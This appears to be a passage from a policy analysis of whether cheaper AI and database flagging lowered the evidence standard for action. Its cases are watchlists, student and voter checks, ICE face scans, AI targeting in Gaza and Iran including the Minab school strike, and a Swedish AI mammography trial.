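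Agencies also approve nearly all nominations. Worthy News' *US Terrorist Database Grows Rapidly* reports figures that the government disclosed in a lawsuit. Nominations rose from 227,932 in the 2009 financial year to 468,749 in 2013, and the government rejected only about 1% of the 2013 nominations. On its own, the low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers approve names with little scrutiny or that agencies discard weak cases before nominating anyone.

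The whole list held 680,000 people, according to documents leaked to The Intercept (2014). Worthy News says it grew by more than 1.5 million over those five years, but that figure seems to count nominations, many of which must have been updates or duplicates. More than 40% of the people on the list had no recognised affiliation with a terrorist group, though some of them may still have been dangerous, since lone attackers don't belong to a group.

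The list grew from 120,000 names in 2003 to almost 2 million 20 years later, according to a Senate committee report covered by NBC News. The government's privacy oversight board later counted just over a million people, about 6,000 of them American. The two totals may reflect different ways of counting records, and neither shows how strong the evidence was. But the committee's staff said that some people on the list don't meet even the standard of reasonable suspicion.

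The clearest sign of a lower standard dates from 2010. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner. His father had warned American officials about him, but he wasn't on the main watchlist. The Washington Post reported a year later that officials had changed the rules so that a single tip they judged credible could be enough to list someone. Easy flagging had little to do with this change. Officials lowered the standard on purpose after a mistake that had almost killed hundreds of people. In terms of the formula, they had raised their estimate of C_FN.

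The growth in 2025 had a different cause. President Trump ordered officials to designate drug cartels as terrorist organisations, which the FBI told The Washington Times (2025) allowed it to put their members on the list. Within a month, intelligence officials added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to the classified database that feeds the watchlist, according to ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025). Fox News' *US blocks 10K narco-terrorists as terror watchlist swells by 85K in 2025* puts the year's additions to the watchlist at more than 85,000. The government widened the definition of a terrorist, but that doesn't necessarily change how much evidence it requires that someone meets it. Tricia Bacon, a professor at American University, pointed out in The Washington Times that the US already tracked cartel members as members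 of criminal organisations, so some of these people weren't new suspects. A critic in the same article feared that innocent people could be included because of loose links to a cartel.

Checking the public against the list can also produce errors. According to Just Security's account of the oversight board's review, 40% of people the system first flags as possible matches turn out to be somebody else. To prevent such mistakes, an officer who gets an alert is supposed to phone the FBI's screening centre, which checks the person's identity. GAO found that in 12 of 26 interviews, local police said officers didn't consistently report these encounters when they should. The alert also includes an instruction not to mention the watchlist to the person stopped, so an innocent person may never learn what to dispute. Of 268 listed Americans who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, the government removed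 about a third from the list. Some of those removed may have been listed correctly until new information arrived, and people who complain are not a random sample.

Courts have mostly left the standard unchanged. In 2019, a federal judge in Virginia, Anthony Trenga, ruled in *Elhady v. Kable* that the watchlist violated the constitutional rights of the Americans on it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. Another appeals court accepted reasonable suspicion as the standard for the No Fly List, a smaller list with stricter criteria that bars people from boarding planes. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List. The government had promised not to relist him based on current information, but the Court reasoned that it could still do so if he acted in similar ways again. The ruling makes it harder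 for the government to end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the list, but it doesn't raise the standard of evidence for listing someone.

### 1.3 million foreign students

In spring 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) checked almost every foreign student in the country against a police database. Andre Watson, a senior official at ICE, the department's immigration enforcement agency, explained how in testimony to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

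Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, took two to three weeks to run just under 1.3 million names through the police database in batches, using an ordinary database search. They got more than 16,000 hits and narrowed these to about 6,400, partly by checking that the student and the person in the database were the same. Watson, who had been in his post for more than four years, knew of no earlier effort on this scale involving students.

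A hit was weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the police database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Akshar Patel, whose lawsuit led to the hearing, was in it because of a citation for reckless driving, and the record said that the case had been dismissed. The government later found only 23 cases in which it had matched a student to the wrong person. The matching was therefore very accurate, but a correct match shouldn't have been enough to decide a student's future.

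ICE sent the names to the State Department in batches. On 1 April, at 4:58 in the afternoon, Watson emailed a list of 735 students. The reply came at 3:35 the next day. It asked DHS to terminate the records of students who had no valid visa, and asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of the rest. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS official ordered staff to terminate everyone on the list. That works out at 1.2 seconds per student, the same as the average at Cigna. (In a California case that Reason describes, Judge Jeffrey White attributed the 15 minutes to the State Department, but the emails put them at DHS.)

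An expired visa was also a poor reason to act, because a visa lets a student enter the country, and the student can remain lawfully after it expires. Patel's visa had expired, but the government's lawyer agreed that he had been in the country lawfully throughout.

Watson maintained that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. They may well have done so, but a case's outcome doesn't seem to have affected what happened to the student. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, an Indian computer science graduate, lost her student record over a shoplifting charge that a court had dismissed in 2023, even though the spreadsheet ICE used listed the result as "DISMISSED".

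The government mainly argued that terminating a record did not end anyone's right to be in the country. Watson called it a "red flag" for universities to follow up. But officials had selected "failure to maintain status" as the reason for terminating Patel's record, and the department's website tells students in that position to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. The government's lawyer, Johnny Walker, conceded that this wasn't necessarily the right choice. He guessed that staff had picked it because no other item in the drop-down menu had a box for details of the hit. If he was right, staff recorded a lead as a finding partly because of the form's layout. Judge Ana Reyes suggested that ICE could have written to the universities instead.

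The effective standard clearly fell here, as the same office's earlier terminations show. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, the office initiated about six terminations in 2024 and about 5,500 in the first months of 2025. The earlier ones followed evidence of an emergency, such as a student having guns or threatening to kill a teacher. In 2025, ICE acted on a dismissed shoplifting charge. The written rules hadn't changed. They allow a student to lose status over a crime only after a conviction for a violent offence that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

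Watson testified that the agency's leadership had ordered the search, so this wasn't drift. The ability to run batches of names had also existed before anyone used it on students in this way. The batch search made the scale possible, since an office that handled half a dozen cases a year could not have found 6,400 students by investigating them.

ICE reinstated the records after courts across the country intervened. In March 2026, a month after a similar decision for Patel, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that terminating Bushireddy's record was arbitrary and barred the government from ending it for any reason not in the law. The State Department has done less to undo its part. It revoked more than 3,000 valid visas after receiving the lists, and courts can't review those decisions. A student whose visa was revoked may stay and finish a degree, but needs a new visa to return after a trip home.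 The American Institute of Physics reports that the mass terminations haven't resumed, although the State Department says it revoked 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly after encounters with police.

### Voters and the SAVE database

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a federal system that agencies originally used to check whether an immigrant qualified for a benefit. States could also check voters with it, but only one at a time and for a fee, which gave them a reason to check only people they already doubted. The Texas Tribune's *As Texas embraces federal immigration database to verify voter citizenship* (2025) describes how the Trump administration removed both limits. States can now upload whole voter rolls at no charge and search by Social Security number. SAVE matches the records without using AI.

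States made some 60 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026. In December 2025, when the total was 47.5 million, the Justice Department official Harmeet Dhillon announced that the checks had found "several thousand noncitizens" on the rolls. That is roughly one record in 10,000. *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (NPR, 2025) reports that the department declined to say whether officials had confirmed these cases or only flagged them.

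Many of the people wrongly flagged are naturalised US citizens, because SAVE doesn't always have a record of their naturalisation. Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and sent counties a list of 2,724 possible noncitizens. Counties then wrote to people on the list asking them to prove their citizenship. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that hundreds of them had registered through the state's driving licence agency, which requires them to prove their citizenship and keeps a copy of the proof. The state hadn't checked those files first. HMRC made the same mistake when it suspended payments to parents whose jobs were in its own payroll data. A letter is a milder step than a stopped payment, provided the voter sees it in time.

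ProPublica's *SAVE Tool Keeps Mistakenly Flagging Voters as Noncitizens, Sparking Confusion for States* (2026) reports that Missouri officials told local clerks to stop flagged voters from casting ballots until their status was settled, but hundreds of those voters turned out to be citizens. PolitiFact adds that DHS has had to correct results it sent to several states.

In Texas the standard had been low for years. In 2019 the state flagged about 95,000 voters by comparing the roll with old driving licence records, and many were citizens who had naturalised since getting their licences. The 2025 list was far shorter and probably more accurate, so the cheaper search may have led to fewer citizens being asked to prove their citizenship than in 2019. Missouri's instruction looks more like a real lowering of the standard, because it let an unconfirmed match keep someone from voting, but confirming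 that would require knowing how clerks handled doubtful registrations before the bulk checks began.

In June 2026, Judge Sooknanan ruled that the expanded system was unlawful. She found that officials had knowingly broken laws against centralising Americans' personal data (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). She was also concerned that states could wrongly remove voters. James Percival, the general counsel of DHS, replied that the left was fighting to stop the government "from solving problems they insist do not exist". The Justice Department said it would keep defending the use of SAVE to verify citizenship. In September, the Supreme Court let the administration use the system (Hutzler, 2026, *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*).

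### Face scans in the street

Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers carry on their phones, uses AI to recognize faces. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app compares it with government photographs, including those taken at border crossings. The result can include a name, nationality and immigration history. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and later obtained a DHS document stating that people can't refuse a scan. The government keeps each new photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen.

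Police departments usually have a written rule that a face match is only a lead, but ICE seems to treat a match as conclusive. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the face-matching app indicated that the person was a foreigner. This is Thompson's account of what officials said, and it doesn't show how often officers have disregarded such evidence.

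An officer might have some reason to doubt a birth certificate, which has no photograph and could belong to someone else, but a face match can also be wrong. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. Even a correct match doesn't establish whether the person is a citizen today, because someone who entered on a visa in 2010 may have since naturalised. Officials made much the same error with the students' records and the voter rolls, where they identified people correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about them.

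DHS says the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high threshold for declaring a match, and searches only limited immigration data. A high threshold should make the app return fewer wrong names, but it doesn't correct out-of-date records. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over the use of the app, alleging that officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

In September 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier to stop people by suspending an order that had restricted immigration stops in Los Angeles based on factors such as ethnicity, language and type of work. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the decision, reasoned that such stops are usually brief and that officers promptly release anyone who turns out to be a citizen or lawfully present. A fast, accurate scan could make short stops and prompt release more common. But if officers may disregard a birth certificate because of a match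 in the app, a citizen who has been misidentified loses the most obvious way to end the stop.

If Thompson's account is accurate, the standard for detaining someone who has proof of citizenship is now lower, because officers no longer have to give much weight to a document that would once have counted heavily. The change is harder to judge for people without documents. Officers used to rely on questioning, which can also go badly wrong, and a good match may well be better evidence than an officer's impression of someone's accent.

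## Did AI target generation lower the standard for strikes?

A commander who trusts a wrong target can't undo the strike, whereas an immigration officer who trusts a wrong match can release the person the next day. Mistakes are also harder to discover in war than in a benefit office, because the people killed can't appeal and investigators often can't reach the site. Under the threshold formula, such irreversible harm requires very strong evidence, unless missing a real target would lead to a similar number of deaths.

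Israel used AI to help find targets on a large scale in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States did the same in Iran from February 2026. In both cases, leaders had also relaxed the rules on strikes or removed safeguards, so the effect of the software is hard to isolate. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officers.

### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An army may attack enemy fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to:

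- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

Under the protocol, the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt applies both to people and to buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a school.

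Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duties to verify targets and take precautions binding on every state anyway, as customary law. States have disagreed more about the presumption in doubtful cases. The Pentagon accepted a version of it in its 2023 revision of the law of war manual, telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

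"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A pilot under fire might have seconds to decide, while a planner choosing buildings for the first day of a war may have weeks. The duty should therefore become more demanding as checks get easier. Having too many targets to check them all is a weak excuse if the army could have attacked fewer.

An army can lower its standard for strikes by accepting weaker evidence that a man is a fighter or by accepting more civilian deaths when it kills him. Flagging software mainly affects the standard of evidence. The number of civilian deaths to accept is a question of proportionality, which an army can't settle with better evidence about the target.

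### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used two main systems to generate targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. According to Israeli military figures reported by the Guardian, the army struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. In 2014, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days.

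Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Signs that could raise a score included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though in wartime many innocent people also lose phones and flee from one address to another.

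At one point early in the war, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. Before approving a strike on one of them, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on the name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that rate, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would have taken about nine years. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the army often bombed him there. Some officers said the man had sometimes left before the bomb fell.

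### How good is a 10% error rate?

According to +972, the army approved general use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 names, roughly 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

A random sample is a sound way to measure how often flags are correct, and 90% is much better than most of the systems in the welfare cases achieved. But someone affiliated with Hamas isn't necessarily a fighter, because Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. One of +972's sources said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry whom he didn't consider militants.

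One officer said that on days when too few people scored above the usual cutoff, the army also attacked people with lower scores, because superiors kept demanding, "Bring us more targets". The hit rate for those people was probably below 90%. If this account is correct, the effective standard for killing someone depended partly on how many other targets the army had that day.

### Israel's reply

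The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. It also said its rules require an individual assessment of each target, including the expected harm to civilians, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

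The first denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk that the Guardian found on video. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from a list of known ones, though he added that people made the decisions.

The +972 officers also said that a person approved each name, but they complained that the approval was a formality. The army's statement that its rules require an individual assessment doesn't show how thorough those assessments were.

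### What commanders decided

In December 2024, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that within hours of the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of ordinary militants and minor military sites, and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and had rarely been allowed to endanger ten or more. The Times also found that the army soon ran out of targets vetted before the war and turned to AI to find new ones.

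The Washington Post reported the same month that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier interviewed by the Post said that in some cases, poorly trained staff attacked people without confirming the prediction.

| | Before October 2023 | Early in the war | What changed it |
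|---|---|---|---|
| Who the army could target at home (+972) | Senior commanders, a few dozen people | Any member of the armed groups | Commanders |
| How much evidence had to confirm a Lavender prediction (Washington Post) | Two pieces | One piece | Commanders |
| How many civilians a strike could endanger (New York Times) | Often none, rarely ten or more | Up to 20 | Commanders |
| How quickly staff could produce names (+972) | One at a time, after long investigation | Tens of thousands from a scored population | Software |

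The army ordered the lower evidentiary standard described in the second row; it didn't result from reviewers being overworked. The decision to target every militant also came before the army approved general use of Lavender's list, so the policy seems to have created a need for the software rather than the reverse. But the army could hardly have carried out the policy by hand. According to +972, confirming one senior commander's rank, address and movements used to take a long investigation, which was manageable for a few dozen people but impossible for 37,000.

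The limits on how many civilians a strike could endanger probably affected the death toll more than Lavender's errors did. +972 reports a limit of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant, close to the Times's figure, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. If the army attacked 100 people on Lavender's list and killed 15 bystanders each time, ten of the targets would be on the list by mistake. The 1,500 bystanders would die even if every name were right. Many strikes killed fewer people than the limits allowed, but even at two bystanders per strike, the bystanders killed would outnumber the misidentified men by 20 to one.

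The Israeli military told the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had continued to follow the law. It had reason to change them, because the attack had killed about 1,200 people and made missing a militant look much more dangerous. American officials reasoned similarly when they loosened the criteria for the terrorism watchlist after the attempted airliner bombing in 2009. By the same logic, the rules should tighten as the danger recedes, and the Times reported that Israel did tighten some of them from November 2023.

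### How analysts read the evidence

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2024 that nothing in that law forbids an army from using tools like the Gospel and Lavender. In his view, whether their use is legal depends on how commanders use the output in a particular attack, which outsiders seldom know. Human Rights Watch warned that the tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations, and that using them could lead to unlawful attacks.

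The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, draws on media investigations to conclude that the Israeli military did too little to corroborate targets that AI recommended. It points out that a person making the final decision can still be wrong if the machine's reasons sound persuasive. The military has argued that such tools make its analysts more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. This may be true in individual cases, since an analyst who sees more intelligence can also find reasons not to strike. But outsiders can't test the claim without seeing the files for targets that analysts rejected.

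Most of these disagreements concern whether the strikes were lawful and how good the tools were. Reports by +972 and the Washington Post both suggest that the army accepted weaker evidence than before. However, both rely on unnamed sources, and the army disputes +972's description of the system.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. Democracy Now! reports that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner, but Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter. The data company Palantir then took over. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and suggested how to attack it.

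Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or over 340 a day on average. (The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is covered in "What can lawmakers, agencies and AI suppliers do?")

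Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike. As in Gaza, this doesn't tell us how much the commanders checked the targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Central Command, which ran the campaign, could have spent the hours it saved on checking the targets or on proposing more.

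Maven had well-known weaknesses. In 2024 it reportedly recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow, according to the Brennan Center. These figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognises objects in images. The most notorious strike of the war seems to have been caused by something other than a recognition error.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military, and its building had once been part of the same compound. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis for Just Security, puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

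A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, also reports at least 157 deaths. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some news outlets treat as the total death toll and others as the number of children killed.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Amnesty International said the weapon was probably a Tomahawk missile, which only American forces used in this war, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*.

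### A record nobody updated

Amnesty says the building had been separate from the rest of the compound since at least 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

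EconoTimes summarizes Bloomberg's account of what happened next, which comes from people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

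The excessive confidence sounds like automation bias, but an old record can mislead people in any system. Bloomberg's sources may also have had reasons to blame the software or their colleagues. The report attributes the recommendation to Maven as a whole, so Claude's part in it is unclear.

Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for "expediency", which makes it harder to blame the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these warnings appeared as alerts inside the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. If both reports are right, staff relied on the machine's recommendation while disregarding alerts about the data behind it. They seem to have favored whichever output let the work continue, rather than trusting computers in general.

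### Would it have happened without AI?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives the main rival explanation, that Maven passed on a mistake people had made years earlier. A human reviewer who relied on the outdated record, and didn't compare recent satellite images with older ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

A close precedent from 1999 involved no AI. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have prevented the mistake didn't show that the embassy had moved. The Decoder also reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The central database dates from the 1980s and still has to be updated by hand, and its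 replacement is years behind schedule.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades, while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. So the shortage of people able to check targets began before the number of targets surged, although the surge would have made the shortage matter more.

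The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a war. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it also requested vetting isn't known. If vetting was normal for the first day of earlier wars and Central Command skipped it in 2026, the effective standard fell. If staff did vet the school and missed the change, the check was poor, but the standard may have been the same as before.

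The check need not have taken long. Suppose an analyst takes two hours (an invented figure) to compare recent images of a site with old ones and look it up in public sources. Checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 analysts. If this found one occupied school and saved 150 lives, it would have taken about 13 hours of work per life. Semafor mentions new walls, a separate entrance and a fair amount of public information about the school, so the check would probably have found it. The sites were fixed buildings and the United States began the attack, so it is hard to see why a week of checking would have been infeasible.

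Even if the other 999 targets had all been military, the one with the weakest evidence would still have been based on a record several years out of date.

### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

In 2022, the Pentagon launched Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a strategy that called for more planning before an attack, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were and a detailed analysis of the risks to them. Allam (2026) reported for ProPublica, in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year.

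More than a dozen current and former national security staff also told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a top priority. Faster software doesn't explain these deliberate decisions.

Unlike hiring or overwork, the cuts affected the chain of four links by removing civilian-harm specialists, whose check was fairly independent of the database. An ordinary target analyst asks whether a building is military, and a database entry that labels it military may seem to settle the question. A civilian-harm specialist starts by asking who is there, and in Minab the answer would have included a school. The specialists might still have missed the school if they had too few people to assess 1,000 sites or started with places where they already expected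 civilians.

The evidence on Minab supports a combination of causes. The false record came first and had nothing to do with AI. The Pentagon then weakened one of the checks that might have caught it, and Maven helped staff turn records into a long list of targets very quickly. The school probably would not have been on the list without the false record. If staff had not used Maven, the list might have been shorter or taken longer to prepare, but a building next to an IRGC base could easily have been on it anyway.

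### The UN mission's findings

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had struck the school and committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as quoted in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The report isn't binding, but international courts could eventually use it, according to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026).

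The mission found no evidence that Iran was using the school for military purposes. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school intentionally. That finding doesn't contradict his statement, because an attacker can be reckless without intending to hit a school.

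Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so the ignored warnings that CNN reported could be important evidence of it. An officer who saw an old record and had no reason to doubt it might only be careless, but one who dismissed an alert that the record was out of date is much more likely to have been reckless. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) finds that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

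The mission also gave a somewhat different account of why the Americans chose the site. According to Ynetnews, it said they relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The leaks from the Pentagon review emphasise the outdated label. Both accounts could be true if the report about the commander seemed plausible because the database listed the building as military. But if the tip was the main reason for the strike, Maven's recommendation mattered less than Bloomberg's account suggests.

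The mission also faulted a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day. Rona explains that the mission considered the attack disproportionate because it used a missile that spreads fragments over a wide area. This was a failure to take precautions in choosing the weapon, which a better system for generating targets would not have prevented.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command has since tightened its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity, and they must do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorises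 a strike.

These changes use AI to make checks less work, as Dana's agency could with software that fetches payslips. A program could compare every proposed target with public maps and recent satellite images, which would take people thousands of hours. But Maven still can't correct the official database. If it detects a playground at a "naval facility", someone has to believe the alert and act on it. According to CNN, officials ignored similar warnings before the strike. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such error.

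The Pentagon's investigation could answer several of these questions, including whether anyone requested target vetting and how long staff spent on the site. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

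## When has cheaper flagging kept or raised the standard?

Central Command added checks to Maven only after the strike on Minab, whereas researchers in Sweden built checks into a breast-screening programme from the start. Their trial is the best evidence that software can produce flags at very little cost without lowering the standard for action.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The roughly 7% that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, while nearly all the rest went to one.

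| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Hit rate of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. They also did 44% fewer readings. In Fenton's study of older software, by contrast, recalls rose by almost a third, but radiologists found hardly any more cancers.

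The higher hit rate doesn't prove that the standard didn't drop, because an average can rise while the weakest cases get weaker. But healthy women in both groups had about a 1.5% chance of being recalled, so detecting more cancers didn't mean recalling healthy women more often.

The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), cover cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

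Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, so needless treatment is less of a worry, though still possible.

### Who decided on a recall

The software couldn't recall anyone for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the protocol in the most detail. Radiologists could see the software's score from the beginning, but they read the image themselves before turning on its marks for possible cancer. To avoid needless recalls, the researchers limited these marks to the roughly 30% of mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could send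 a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

Radiologists were told to recall women whose mammograms the software scored in the most suspicious 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women and cleared about 400. Officials in Xinjiang also seem to have acted on flags by default, but they cleared almost nobody. A default of acting on flags therefore needn't determine the outcome if reviewers have the time, skill and freedom to disagree.

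Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists, and hoped to use this to make them slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. Quicker recall at high scores need not mean a lower standard, because the score is itself evidence of cancer. In the first 80,000 women, about one in 14 mammograms that scored 10 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 5,000 among scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who required the same probability of cancer in both groups could therefore recall a woman for a faint shadow in the first group but not in the second.

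The software also reduced the radiologists' workload by 48,444 readings. Sweden already screened all these women and paid for two readings each, so radiologists could use the flags to decide where a second reading was worth doing. At Dana's agency, by contrast, the software added 4,500 files.

One clinic did all the reading, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so the results may not apply to a hospital with junior staff. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists might rely too heavily on the software once studies have shown that it is safe.

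### Fewer stops in New York

Software could also raise a standard by advising against poorly supported actions. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied 760,502 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. They trained a statistical model on stops from 2009 and 2010. For each of 288,158 later stops, they used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon, based on what the officer recorded knowing before the stop.

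In 43% of the later stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was 1% or less. The 6% of stops with the highest estimates produced half the weapons, so police could have found that many by making only about 17,000 of the 288,000 stops. Finding 90% of the weapons would have taken 58% of the stops. Most of the weapons were knives.

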